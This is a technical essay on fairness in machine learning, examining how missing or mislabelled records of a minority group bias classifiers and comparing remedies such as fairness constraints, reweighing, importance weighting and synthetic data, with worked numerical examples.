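Face recognition provides the clearest evidence that removing a group from the training data can harm that group. *Frequency Matters* (2025) trained one model on a collection of faces balanced across four ethnic groups, and four more on the same collection with a different group removed each time. Accuracy on the missing group fell sharply every time. By the usual measures of bias, most of these models were also less fair than the balanced one. The exception was the model trained without Caucasian faces, whose accuracy was more even across groups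 because it was much lower on Caucasian faces.

A face model has to tell individuals apart, and the features that distinguish people in one group may be less useful in another, so one group's records are a poor substitute for another's. But equal shares of the training data do not produce equal error rates. *DenseFace* (2026) reports on a standard model trained on a balanced collection. At a cutoff where the model wrongly matched 1 in 1,000 pairs of different Caucasian people, it wrongly matched about 4 in 1,000 pairs of Indian people and 6 in 1,000 pairs of African people. Adjusting how the model compares faces, without changing the training data, brought the Indian and African rates below 1.5 in 1,000.

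Results on chest X-rays fall between the face and income results. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that a model did best for men and for patients aged 40 to 64, and that its performance closely followed the groups' shares of the training data. But it did not vary the shares, and disease may be harder to detect in some age groups for other reasons. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray* (2023) varied them by training models on 0%, 50% and 100% women. If imbalance were the only cause of the gap, a model should do better on whichever sex is the majority in its training data. For most diseases that did not happen, and for collapsed lungs in the NIH data, the model did better on men even when it had trained only on women. In Ceccon and colleagues' experiment on the NIH data, deleting all the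 women from the training data lowered women's true positive rate from 0.44 to 0.39, while labelling every sick woman in the training data as healthy lowered it to 0.03.

### The EU AI Act

Ceccon and colleagues offer their findings to help providers comply with the EU AI Act, whose Article 10 sets rules for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. They must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and providers must examine them for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The article sets no minimum share or count for any group. The experiments suggest that if a provider only matched the population's shares, its system could still have a large gap in error rates,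 particularly if the labels were wrong or the added records came from unusual sites. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

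## Restoring missing positive examples

When positive examples from group B are missing at random, the remaining ones are representative of the missing ones. Blum and Stangl describe two ways to use them to recover the classifier that complete data would have produced. One repairs the data by giving the remaining positives more weight. The other leaves the data unchanged and adds a fairness constraint to training.

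### How ordinary training goes wrong

In Blum and Stangl's model, each group has its own best classifier, and the learner can see or infer which group a person belongs to. Both classifiers accept the same share of their group. A person's true label differs from the best classifier's decision with probability η, which is below 1/2 and the same for everyone. This noise is the part of the outcome that the features cannot predict, rather than recording error. For example, an applicant with a good credit history may fall ill and default. These assumptions give the two groups equal base rates. As before, only B's positives go missing, and each stays in the data with probability b.

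Suppose group A has 7,200 people and group B has 1,800, the best classifier accepts half of each group, and both the noise and b are 1/3. The counts for group B are as follows.

| People in B whom the best classifier would | Negatives | True positives | Positives left in the data | Positives left, weighted by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept | 300 | 600 | 200 | 600 |
| reject | 600 | 300 | 100 | 300 |

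Ordinary training gives people with similar features whichever label is more common among them. In the first row, negatives now outnumber positives 300 to 200, so the model rejects everyone in that row, and it also rejects everyone in the second. Rejecting all of B looks like an improvement on the training data, where it makes 300 errors and the best classifier makes 400. In the population, it makes 900 errors and the best classifier makes 600.

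The model makes this mistake whenever

b × (1 − η) < η

With noise of 1/3, ordinary training learns the wrong rule once more than half of B's positives are missing. Without noise this never happens, because everyone the best classifier would accept is positive, and a few remaining positives are enough to learn the rule. Missing positives can also be harmless when there is some noise. If the classifier in the running example, with its true positive rate of 0.8 and false positive rate of 0.2, is the best available, the noise is 0.2 and training fails only when b, the share of B's positives that remain, falls below 1/4. Losing half of B's positives would distort several measurements, but ordinary training would still learn the right rule.

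### Weighting the remaining positives by 1/b

Weighting counts an error on a positive record of B as 1/b errors. In the table, each remaining positive record of B counts as three, which restores the original majority in both rows. With enough data, the weighted error equals the error in the full population for every possible classifier, so minimizing one minimizes the other. This holds regardless of the base rates and the noise, provided b is correct and is the same for all of B's positives.

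Weighting is equivalent to lowering the cutoff for B. A model trained on the unweighted data should accept people in B when their estimated probability of being positive exceeds b/(1 + b), which is 1/4 here. In the data, 40% of people in the first row and 14% in the second are positive, so this cutoff correctly accepts the first row and rejects the second. Favier and colleagues note that, in general, correcting for this kind of omission changes only where the cutoff falls, never the ranking of people within a group.

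The difficulty is finding b. Blum and Stangl infer it by comparing the groups. A has one positive for every negative, and B has 300 positives for 900 negatives, so b must be 1/3 if the true ratios are equal. This estimate is correct only if the groups have equal base rates. If B's true base rate were 1/3, A's were 1/2 and no records were missing, the same method would give a b of 1/2 rather than 1. The resulting weight of 2 would lower B's cutoff to 1/3, and the lender would approve people who will probably default.

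### Training under an equal opportunity constraint

The second method does not need b. The learner considers only classifiers whose true positive rates on the biased data are equal in the two groups, and looks for the one with the fewest errors on that data. The best classifier meets this constraint because its true positive rate is the same in both groups, and label-dependent omission does not change that rate.

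Rejecting all of B no longer reduces the model's total error. It would give B a true positive rate of zero, and since the two groups' rates must be equal, the model would have to reject all of A too. In the example, rejecting the people in B whom the model should accept removes 100 errors on the biased data, but rejecting the corresponding group in A, which has 2,400 positives and 1,200 negatives, adds 1,200.

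Blum and Stangl prove that the constraint recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)b − η) > 0

where r is B's share of the population before any records go missing. The inequality is about the people whom the best classifier accepts:

- (1 − r)(1 − 2η) is the surplus of positives over negatives among those in A. A share 1 − η of them are positive and a share η negative, so the surplus per person is 1 − 2η.
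- r((1 − η)b − η) is the same surplus in B, where only a share b of the positives remain. It is negative when ordinary training would fail.

The constraint therefore works as long as positives outnumber negatives when the two groups are pooled. With noise and b both at 1/3, this holds if B is less than three quarters of the population. If B is less than half of the population and the noise is below 1/3, it holds for every b above zero. A smaller B makes the condition easier to meet because A's complete data then make up more of the pool.

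The proof also has to exclude less obvious alternatives. Blum and Stangl show that if a classifier wrongly accepts some people in a group and wrongly rejects others, correcting both kinds of mistake together, in a proportion that keeps the true positive rate fixed, reduces its error on the biased data. That leaves classifiers with only one kind of mistake, which equal opportunity forces to be the same size in both groups. The error changes linearly with the size of the mistake, so the minimum must be at one of the extremes: the best classifier, rejecting everyone, or accepting everyone. The inequality rules out rejecting everyone, and accepting everyone is never better than the best classifier when only positives are missing. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

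Equalized odds recovers the best classifier under the same inequality, and here there is a simple reason. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the overall error is

(share of positives) × (1 − TPR) + (share of negatives) × FPR

with both shares taken over the two groups together. The omission cuts B's base rate from 50% to 25%, but the pooled share of positives falls only from 50% to 46%. The constraint makes the learner use the pooled figure. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, prove a related result. If the best classifier satisfies equalized odds and the bias leaves the pooled shares of positives and negatives unchanged, the constraint recovers that classifier however badly the bias distorts the mix of groups within each label.

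### Why demographic parity fails

Demographic parity fails even without noise, because the missing positives make a perfect classifier violate it on the data. In the running example, if the features predict the label perfectly, the most accurate way to comply is to accept 250 unqualified people in B, which raises B's selection rate on the data to one half. But in the population, this rule accepts 62.5% of B and 50% of A.

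Sharma and Deshpande state conditions under which demographic parity would recover the best classifier. Those conditions always hold without noise or wrong labels, which contradicts this example. They assume in their proof that omission leaves a classifier's selection rate in B unchanged, but label-dependent omission changes it.

As Blum and Stangl point out, weighting also imposes parity, but it does so by equalizing the base rates in the training data, without constraining the model's selections. A parity constraint equalizes the selections themselves and leaves the data uncorrected.

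### When some labels are wrong as well

Blum and Stangl next give a share m of B's remaining positives a negative label, as might happen if a prejudiced manager scored the applications. A wrong label changes the counts twice as much as a missing record, because it removes one positive and adds one negative. This is consistent with the experiments of Ceccon and colleagues, where wrong labels had a much larger effect than deletions, although those deletions were random across the whole group.

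Equalized odds doesn't work when labels are wrong. Suppose there is no noise, and B has 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, but 200 of the positives are labeled negative. A perfect classifier accepts all 1,000 positives. In the data, 200 of them count as false positives among 1,200 negatives, a rate of 17%, while A's false positive rate is zero. Equalized odds therefore rules out the perfect classifier. Equal opportunity still holds because it uses only the records labeled positive, and the classifier accepts all of them.

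Weighting also works when wrong labels are the only problem. Here the data contain 800 positive labels and 1,200 negative ones, and a weight of 1.5 on the positives restores A's one-to-one ratio. Blum and Stangl prove that, with this weight, the correct label has the majority on each side of the best classifier's boundary.

Weighting can fail when some of B's negatives are missing too. In Blum and Stangl's example there is no noise and a quarter of each group is positive. The data keep all of B's positives but only a third of its negatives, and half of the positives carry a negative label. If B has 2,400 people, these are the numbers:

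- 600 of the 1,800 negatives remain.
- All 600 positives remain, but 300 of them have a negative label.
- Of the 1,200 records, 300 have a positive label, which is exactly one quarter.

B's base rate looks correct, so the weight is 1 and weighting changes nothing. But the people whom the model should accept now have 300 positive and 300 negative labels, so accepting them is no more accurate on the training data than rejecting them. The missing negatives and the wrong labels cancel in B's total but not among these people. If the share of wrong labels rises to 55%, the counts become 270 and 330. The weight is then 1.15, which raises the 270 to only 310, still below 330, and the model rejects all of B.

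Equal opportunity still succeeds. If A has 9,600 people, rejecting all of B saves 60 errors on the biased data but forces the model to reject A's 2,400 positives as well. In general, if a share b₊ of B's positives and a share b₋ of its negatives remain, recovery requires two inequalities:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2m)b₊ − ηb₋) > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)b₋ − η(1 − 2m)b₊) > 0

The first inequality stops the model from rejecting everyone, and the second stops it from accepting everyone. The factor 1 − 2m is the number of correct positive labels minus the number of wrong ones, per remaining positive. If B is at most a quarter of the population and the noise is below 1/3, both inequalities hold for any amount of omission and mislabelling, as long as neither is total.

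| Method | Missing positives | Wrong labels on positives | Both, and missing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity constraint | Recovers, if the inequality holds | Recovers, if the inequality holds | Recovers, if both inequalities hold |
| Equalized odds constraint | Recovers, if the inequality holds | Fails | Fails |
| Weighting B's positives to match A's base rate | Recovers | Recovers | Can fail |
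| Demographic parity constraint | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### Unequal base rates and uneven noise

Training with a fairness constraint can recover the best classifier only if that classifier satisfies the constraint, so recovery depends on the assumptions of equal base rates and equal noise. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested this with simulated data for which they knew the best classifier. They deleted 40% of B's positives and trained a model with an equalized odds constraint, using noise of 0.4 and 30,000 training records. When the best classifier accepted half of each group, the constrained model nearly always agreed with it. When the best classifier accepted 80% of A and 50% of B, the two agreed on only 42% of people in B.

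With this much noise, acceptance rates of 80% and 50% correspond to true base rates of 56% and 50%. That difference of six percentage points was enough to make the method fail, because the best classifier's true positive rates were 0.86 in A and 0.60 in B.

Sharma and Deshpande let the noise vary from person to person, up to a maximum δ, instead of assuming it is uniform. They prove recovery under the same inequalities, with δ in place of η. They still assume equal base rates and say that the best classifier will therefore satisfy equal opportunity, but this does not follow. Suppose the best classifier accepts half of each group, A has no noise, and B has noise of 0.2. Both base rates are 1/2, yet the true positive rate is 1 in A and 0.8 in B. The theorem therefore also needs to assume equal true positive rates, and that assumption is doubtful wherever the features are noisier for B.

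For populations that don't fit the model at all, the constrained model can be compared with a classifier that declines to decide when a person's probability of being positive is between δ and 1 − δ. If this classifier has equal true positive rates and the same inequalities hold, the constrained model agrees with it on everyone it does decide. A smaller δ makes the inequalities easier to satisfy but leaves more people without a guarantee.

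Their most general theorem allows any population and any type of model, but it covers much less omission. It requires the best classifier to remain the best when the label probabilities change by small distortions of size ε. It also requires B's positives and negatives to survive at rates within a factor of 1 ± ε of each other, so B can lose a large share of its examples only if it loses nearly equal shares of both labels. If ε is 0.05 and all the negatives remain, at least 95% of the positives must remain too.

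Favier and colleagues study a different assumption, that people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label in either group. If label-dependent omission then removes positives from B, the ratio of positives to negatives in B should be a fixed multiple of the ratio in A at every combination of features. In one of their toy data sets, the ratios for people with a master's degree are 3/4 for men and 1/2 for women, and the ratios for people with a doctorate are 1 and 2/3. The multiple is 2/3 both times, which suggests that two thirds of the women's positives remain and gives them a weight of 1.5 without assuming equal base rates. A real difference between the groups could produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove that positives are missing. If the assumption is true, repair may also be unnecessary, because a learner could train on A's data alone and apply the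 result to B, as Blum and Stangl note.

### How much data recovery takes

The theorems assume unlimited data. Akpinar and colleagues measured how well the constraint works with limited data, using a simple seven-parameter model in which B makes up 20% of the population and noise is 0.4. They omit the −η term from Blum and Stangl's inequality, but their settings also satisfy the correct version. Averaged over 50 runs and all levels of omission, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on 83.7% of test cases with 300 training records, 94.2% with 3,000 and 98.2% with 30,000. Adjusting a trained model's cutoffs to satisfy equalized odds worked about as well.

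The smallest samples have 300 records. About 60 belong to B and 30 of those are positive, so deleting 90% of B's positives leaves only about three to learn from. In that setting, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only 64% of B. B's small share of the data makes the inequality easy to satisfy, but it also means that few positives remain after the deletion.

With 3,000 records, the unconstrained model did better than the constrained one when 20% or less of B's positives were missing. According to the theory, ordinary training at a noise level of 0.4 fails only after B has lost a third of its positives, so below that threshold the constraint has no bias to correct and only adds sampling error.

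The constraint also did little to offset a shortage of records. When Akpinar and colleagues deleted 99% of B's records regardless of label, leaving about 60 of 6,000, agreement on B fell to 69%. Repeated omission also causes a shortage. If each round of hiring removes half of B's remaining positives from the data, about one in a thousand remain after ten rounds. Sharma and Deshpande's condition for endless rounds does not rule out recovery when only positives disappear, but it too assumes unlimited data.

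Maity and colleagues tested bias correction on real records, though the bias was in the groups' shares of the data, not in which positives were missing. They trained models on COMPAS data with and without a strict equalized odds constraint, then tested them on a sample in which four groups defined by race and sex were equally common. The constraint raised accuracy on this sample from 63.4% to 65.2%. It lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 66.0% on test data with the same mix of groups as the training data, so a developer who ran only that second test would have concluded that the constraint made the model worse.

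### When the omission has another form

Both methods assume that every positive in B had the same chance of staying in the data. If that chance depends on people's features, an equal opportunity constraint can do harm. In the earlier example where half of the people with unpromising features had no record, the best classifier's true positive rate in B appeared to be 0.89 instead of 0.8. The constraint would exclude that classifier, although ordinary training on the same data would find it.

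In the worst case, the data contain no positive examples of some kind of person. In the running example, the best classifier accepts 800 positives and 200 negatives in B. Suppose these people come equally from two neighbourhoods, and the data include all of them from the first but none of the 400 positives from the second, perhaps because no lender has operated there. The second neighbourhood then has 100 records, all negative. Reweighting can't help because there are no positive records to weight, so the model rejects the whole neighbourhood.

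An equal opportunity constraint makes the problem worse. On these data, a model that accepts only the first neighbourhood accepts 400 of B's 600 recorded positives, a rate of 0.67 against 0.8 in A. The other 200 are among the people in B whom the best classifier would reject. Accepting 40% of those people closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy, because it adds 80 recorded positives and raises B's measured rate to 0.8. In the population, however, the model accepts only 480 of B's 1,000 positives, a rate of 0.48. It also approves 320 more people who will not repay, while still rejecting the 400 in the second neighbourhood who would. The lender needs repayment records from that neighbourhood to repair this gap.

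## Reweighting, resampling and adding records

To weight B's remaining positives by 1/b, a designer has to estimate b, the share of B's positives still in the data. Reweighing, an older repair that Kamiran and Calders (2011) describe in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, needs no such estimate because it calculates every weight from the training table. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) lists reweighing among four widely studied ways of repairing data before training.

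### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders measure discrimination as the gap between the groups' shares of positives. Reweighing closes that gap in the training data without changing any labels or the overall share of positives. A record from group a with label y gets the weight

w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

where P(a) is the group's share of the records, P(y) is the label's share, and P(a, y) is the share of records with both. The numerator is what P(a, y) would be if group and label were unrelated, so a combination that is rarer than that gets a weight above 1. In their example, companies hired four of five male applicants and two of five female ones. Women are 50% of the applicants and 60% of all applicants got a job, so hired women should make up 30% of the records. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Rejected women get 0.67, hired men 0.75 and the one rejected man 2, after which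 the weighted hiring rate is 60% for both sexes.

In the running example, the training data hold all 8,000 people in A, but only 500 of B's 1,000 positives.

| Records | Count | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 4,000 | 0.947 | 3,789 |
| A, negative | 4,000 | 1.053 | 4,211 |
| B, positive | 500 | 1.421 | 711 |
| B, negative | 1,000 | 0.789 | 789 |

Both groups now have a base rate of 4,500/9,500, or 0.474. This is below the true rate of 0.5 because reweighing preserves the overall share of positives in the table, which the missing records have lowered. B also still has only 15.8% of the total weight (1,500 of 9,500), although it is 20% of the population. Doubling the weight of B's positives, as the 1/b method does, would correct both errors.

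The wrong base rate does little harm here. Reweighing multiplies the odds of being positive by 0.9 in A and by 1.8 in B. Since the omission had halved B's odds, both groups end up at 0.9 times their true odds. A model trained on the weighted data accepts people in either group only if their true probability of being positive is above 0.526, instead of 0.5. Everyone in the running example has a true probability of 0.8 or 0.2, so the higher threshold changes no decisions.

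The error is small because B is small, so its missing positives hardly affect the overall share. If the groups were the same size and nearly all of B's positives were missing, the common base rate would be close to 1/3 and the model would require a true probability of 2/3.

For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate and drop records until the counts match the weighted ones. Uniform sampling chooses these records at random. Preferential sampling chooses the ones closest to the line between acceptance and rejection, on the theory that discrimination affects borderline people most. It was among their best methods for reducing the gap while losing little accuracy. But if B's positives went missing regardless of their features, random duplication is the right choice, because preferential sampling would put too many positives near the line.

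Deleting the column that records group membership is no substitute for either method. On census income data, a decision tree's selection rates for men and women differed by 16.5 percentage points with the sex column and by 16.7 without it.

### When the gap in base rates is real

If B's true base rate were 1/3 and no records were missing, reweighing would still give the same weights and nearly double B's estimated odds of repayment, which were already correct. A bank would then approve anyone in B with more than a 36% chance of repaying, but require 53% in A.

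*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from reweighing in simulations with correct labels, using 3,000 generated data sets of 10,000 patients for each setting. In one setting, a minority group made up a fifth of the patients, and 13.5% of its members had a disease, compared with 10% of everyone else. Reweighing raised the minority's false negative rate from 30.7% to 36.8%, or 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in false negative rates narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from this increase. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have seen an improvement.

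For logistic regression with group membership as an input, there is a formula for the effect. Reweighing shifts the logarithm of each person's odds by

log(odds of being positive in the whole data set) − log(odds of being positive in the person's group)

The overall rate is closer to the larger group's rate, so the smaller group shifts more. The minority's shift of −0.26 means the model flags a patient only if the true probability of disease is above about 56.5%, instead of 50%. When the group with more disease was the majority, its shift was only −0.07 and its false negative rate rose by 2.0 points.

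When the minority had less disease, reweighing lowered its false negative rate by 11.2 points. Reweighing equalized base rates in the weighted data but only halved the difference in selection rates. When the minority had more disease, a decision tree's gap in false negative rates grew from almost zero before reweighing to 4.3 points afterwards.

Ionescu and colleagues use postpartum depression to show that the table alone is not enough to decide whether to reweigh. If clinics screen fewer women from ethnic minorities and so record too few of their cases, reweighing may correct the error. If those women really have more depression and clinics record it accurately, reweighing makes the model miss more of it.

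### Weighting to the population's shares

A designer can also correct B's share of the data. To give B a share λ of the total weight, each of its n_B records gets λ/n_B, and each of A's n_A records gets (1 − λ)/n_A. If B's records are a fair sample of B, setting λ to B's share of the target population makes the weighted error right on average. The cost is that the model now depends heavily on a few records. The effective sample size measures this cost as the number of equally weighted records that would give an estimate the same variance:

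1 / (λ²/n_B + (1 − λ)²/n_A)

Suppose B has 50 of 1,000 records but is half of the target population. With no correction, λ, B's share of the total weight, is 0.05 and the effective sample size is 1,000. The effective sample size falls to 543 at a λ of 0.25 and to 190 with the full correction, at 0.5. Discarding 900 of A's records would also balance the groups but would leave 100 records, although Chatterji and colleagues showed that in the worst case the discarded records are of little use.

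In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan work out how far to correct. If t is B's share of the target population, they prove that the model's expected error there exceeds the lowest achievable by at most

C₁ × (λ − t)² + C₂ × (λ²/n_B + (1 − λ)²/n_A)

The first term is the extra error from training for the wrong population. Its constant, C₁, is proportional to G², where G measures how strongly the two groups pull the model in different directions at the best rule for the target population. With the wrong λ, the training objective has a slope of |λ − t| × G at that rule, so training moves away from it by a distance at most proportional to the slope. The extra error grows with the square of that distance. The second term is the extra error from having few effective records, which equals C₂ divided by the effective sample size.

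The value of λ that minimizes the bound lies between B's share t of the target population and its share s of the training data:

λ* = (1 − γ) × t + γ × s

where

γ = C₂ × (1/n_A + 1/n_B) / (C₁ + C₂ × (1/n_A + 1/n_B))

If γ is 1/2 with the 50 and 950 records above, B should get 27.5% of the weight, halfway between 5% and 50%. With ten times as many records of each group, γ falls to 1/11 and B's best weight rises to 46%. If both groups need the same rule, G is zero and it is best not to reweight, because reweighting would only add variance.

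The proof requires a loss function with a single, well-defined minimum, as in regularized logistic regression, and it assumes that only the groups' shares are wrong. Missing positives in B would violate that assumption. The formula minimizes an upper bound on the error, which may not minimize the error itself.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, had earlier derived the best weight for a simple linear regression in which the groups differ only in their average outcome. It has the same form, with

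γ/(1 − γ) = σ² × k / (n × d² × s × (1 − s))

where σ² is the variance of the noise, k is the number of coefficients, n is the number of records and d is the difference between the groups' averages. Suppose d equals σ. With 50 of 1,000 records from B and a target of half, the best weight for B is 42% in a model with 10 coefficients, and 20% in a model with 95. A complicated model needs more effective records, so it can afford less correction.

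Weights may have little effect on a neural network large enough to fit every training record, since a record with no error adds nothing to the training loss, regardless of its weight. Holstege and colleagues note that weighting noticeably affects deep networks only with enough regularization, which limits how closely a network can fit the data. They apply their weights only to the last layer.

### Tests of partial correction

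The constants in the formula are usually unknown, so Asiaee and Aryan choose γ by cross-validation. They train on part of the data with values of γ from 0 to 1 and keep the value with the lowest error on the rest, where the error is weighted to match the groups' shares of the target population. On artificial data with 2,000 records and 50 features, where B was 10% of the training data and half of the target population, the best weight for B was about 30%. The prediction loss was 0.542 with that weight, 0.551 with no correction and 0.556 with full correction, but these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.04.

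They then created the same mismatch in real data by removing records. On the Adult income data, where women made up 10% of the training records and half of the test records, partial correction raised accuracy from 82.8% to 83.1% and reduced the difference in selection rates between men and women from 0.098 to 0.082. On COMPAS, with race as the group, partial correction raised accuracy from 65.2% to 66.8%, and full correction raised it to 66.5%. A more flexible model on the Adult data scored 83.5% with no correction, 84.0% with full correction and 84.2% with partial correction.

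A harsher test left women as only 1% of the Adult training records. The table shows average accuracy over 20 runs.

| Training records | Women among them | No correction | Full correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 81.5% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| 500 | 5 | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 82.3% | 81.8% | 82.4% |

With 500 records, only five are of women, too few for a model to learn much about women under any weighting scheme. Full correction gives those five records half of the total weight, which reduces the effective sample size to about 20. Accuracy under full correction had a standard deviation of 2.2 points between runs, compared with 0.5 under partial correction. Partial correction was never more than 0.2 points better than no correction in this test, so its main benefit was avoiding the damage that full correction does.

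### Fairness constraints and badly weighted baselines

Researchers usually judge a fairness method by comparing it with ordinary training. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* argues that this comparison can mislead when the groups' shares of the training data are wrong. A penalty for unequal selection rates can increase B's influence on the learned rule. If B started with too little weight, the penalty may improve accuracy by correcting that weight, and the improvement looks like a benefit of fairness. According to the theory, this happens when the penalty moves B's effective weight far enough towards the target share to make up for the accuracy lost to the penalty itself.

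Asiaee and Aryan trained models on 1,000 records from the Adult dataset, 5% of them women, and tested on equal numbers of men and women. Ordinary training scored 74.8%. Adding a demographic parity penalty raised the score to 76.2%, an apparent gain of 1.4 points. Partial correction without the penalty scored 77.5%, so the penalty lowered the score by 1.3 points relative to a properly weighted baseline.

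The argument is sound, but the figures are weak evidence for the size of the effect. In the harsher test above, ordinary training scored 82.3% with the same number of records and even fewer women. Kamiran and Calders's figures for the Adult data imply that about 11% of women and 30% of men are high earners. On a test set with equal numbers of women and men, labelling everyone a low earner would therefore be right about 80% of the time, which is better than any of the three models in the demonstration.

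In the main Adult experiment, adding the parity penalty to partial correction lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 78.5%. The paper calls this 4.6-point difference the true price of parity. But labelling everyone a low earner also satisfies demographic parity exactly and would score about 80%, so parity need not have lowered accuracy by more than about 3.5 points.

This criticism does not apply to Blum and Stangl's result, where the constraint makes up for B's missing positives and the groups' shares are not the main problem. It may apply to Maity and colleagues' experiment, in which an equalized odds constraint raised accuracy on COMPAS data with equal group sizes. Weighting the baseline to equal group sizes might have raised accuracy as much.

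### Duplicated and synthetic records

Duplicating a record has much the same effect as doubling its weight, and it adds no information. A true positive rate of 0.8 measured on five people has a standard error of 0.18. If a developer copies each person's record 100 times, the usual formula gives 0.018, but the real uncertainty has not changed because the 500 records still describe five people. A flexible model may also memorize the copies.

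Adding synthetic records avoids duplicating existing ones. SMOTE, which *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) describes as the standard baseline, creates a new record between two similar minority records. From two borrowers who repaid, with incomes of $30,000 and $40,000, it might create a third with an income of $36,000 who also repaid. This assumes that people between two known positives are positive too, which is often reasonable, but nobody has observed the third borrower. If a lender has no repayment records from one neighbourhood, SMOTE cannot create any that reflect how people there repay.

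Modern generators learn a whole distribution and draw new records from it. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) separates two effects of adding such records. They change the proportions of the four combinations of group and label, which weights could also do, and they introduce error when they don't match real records.

For the change in proportions, they give a formula that covers models without access to group membership. Let R be the odds of being positive in A divided by the odds in B, and let ω be B's share of the positives with a given set of features. Adding accurate positive records of B until the base rates match multiplies the model's odds for people with those features by

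1 + (R − 1) × ω

In the running example, R is 2, so the odds double where all the positives belong to B, rise by half where half of them do, and stay the same where none do. The repair therefore mostly raises the scores of people with features typical of B, including people in A who have those features.

Ma and colleagues also study full balancing, which adds records until all four combinations of group and label are as common as the largest. In the running example, this means adding 3,500 synthetic positives and 3,000 synthetic negatives to B's 1,500 real records. They prove that full balancing reduces the gap in true positive rates under certain conditions. The gap approaches what perfectly balanced real data would give as the number of real records grows and the generator's error shrinks. Drawing more records from a poor generator only reproduces its errors more precisely.

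Full balancing sets every base rate to 1/2, which happens to be correct in the running example. If the true rate were 10% in both groups, a model trained on the balanced data with a cutoff of 0.5 would accept anyone with more than a 10% chance of being positive. Ma and colleagues' guarantee on prediction error applies to the balanced distribution, not to the population. For practical use, they propose choosing how many records to add to each combination by testing on real records, with a limit on the loss of accuracy.

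A generator can also make under-representation worse. *MedEqualizer* (2025) cites one, trained on hospital records, whose output under-represented African American patients. Users of synthetic data also generally cannot know which properties of the real data it preserves, as Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*. Developers often check that pairs of variables are related in the same way in the real and synthetic data, but a generator could pass that test and still get a more complicated pattern wrong.

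*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Synthetic image slices balanced across demographic groups could replace scarce labelled slices from minorities, at a ratio of 100 to 1, without a loss of accuracy or fairness. But the result depended on how the developers combined the synthetic and real data. When they trained a model on 40,000 synthetic and 500 real slices together, there were too few real slices to correct the generator's errors.

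### Borrowing content from the other group

A generator can supply something new about B if it draws on knowledge from outside B's records. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) test this in *BRIDGE the Gap* on models that grade short answers in a science exam for eighth-grade students in California. Human graders had scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers, and on a typical question fewer than 4% of those answers got the top score. The training data therefore contain hardly any examples of good science written in a learner's English.

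The BRIDGE method takes the scientific content of a top-scoring answer by a fluent student and has GPT-4o rewrite it in the style of a real answer by a language learner. A second model then discards rewritten answers that do not look like a student's work. The method assumes that content determines the score and that the groups differ only in language. Like any method that learns about one group from another, it depends on both groups following the same rule, in this case after setting aside the difference in language.

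The researchers used five questions with about 200,000 answers each, but trained on only 1% of the available training data to imitate a shortage. That left roughly 5 to 26 top-scoring answers by learners per question. They added 20 more in four ways and measured bias amplification. Bias amplification is the gap between fluent students and learners in the share of top scores the model gives, minus the same gap in the human scores. The table shows it in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

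| Question | Nothing added | Duplicates | Paraphrases | BRIDGE | New real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 | 1.31 |
| Average | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Duplicating or paraphrasing the few top answers already in the data made little difference on average. All four methods raised the learners' share of top scores in the training data by the same amount, so the change in base rate cannot explain why BRIDGE did better. The new content probably helped. The step that discards unconvincing answers mattered most on question 3, where amplification stayed at 0.71 without it.

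The results vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of up to 1.3 points, so BRIDGE's apparent advantage over real answers could be partly chance. On question 4, neither BRIDGE nor the real answers reduced the bias.

Bias amplification falls if the model gives top scores to more of the learners' top answers, but it also falls if the model wrongly gives top scores to more of their weak answers. Wang, Wu and colleagues do not report the true positive rate for learners' top answers, so the experiment does not establish that BRIDGE improved equal opportunity. They also warn that the method may not suit tests in which language is part of the skill being graded.

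### When cleaning removes the minority

Ordinary data cleaning can shrink a small group before anyone trains a model. Many data sets must follow consistency rules, for example that all records from the same state list the same region. When two records break a rule, a common remedy is to delete one, and cleaning programs look for the smallest set of deletions that removes every conflict. A group whose records contain more errors then loses more records.

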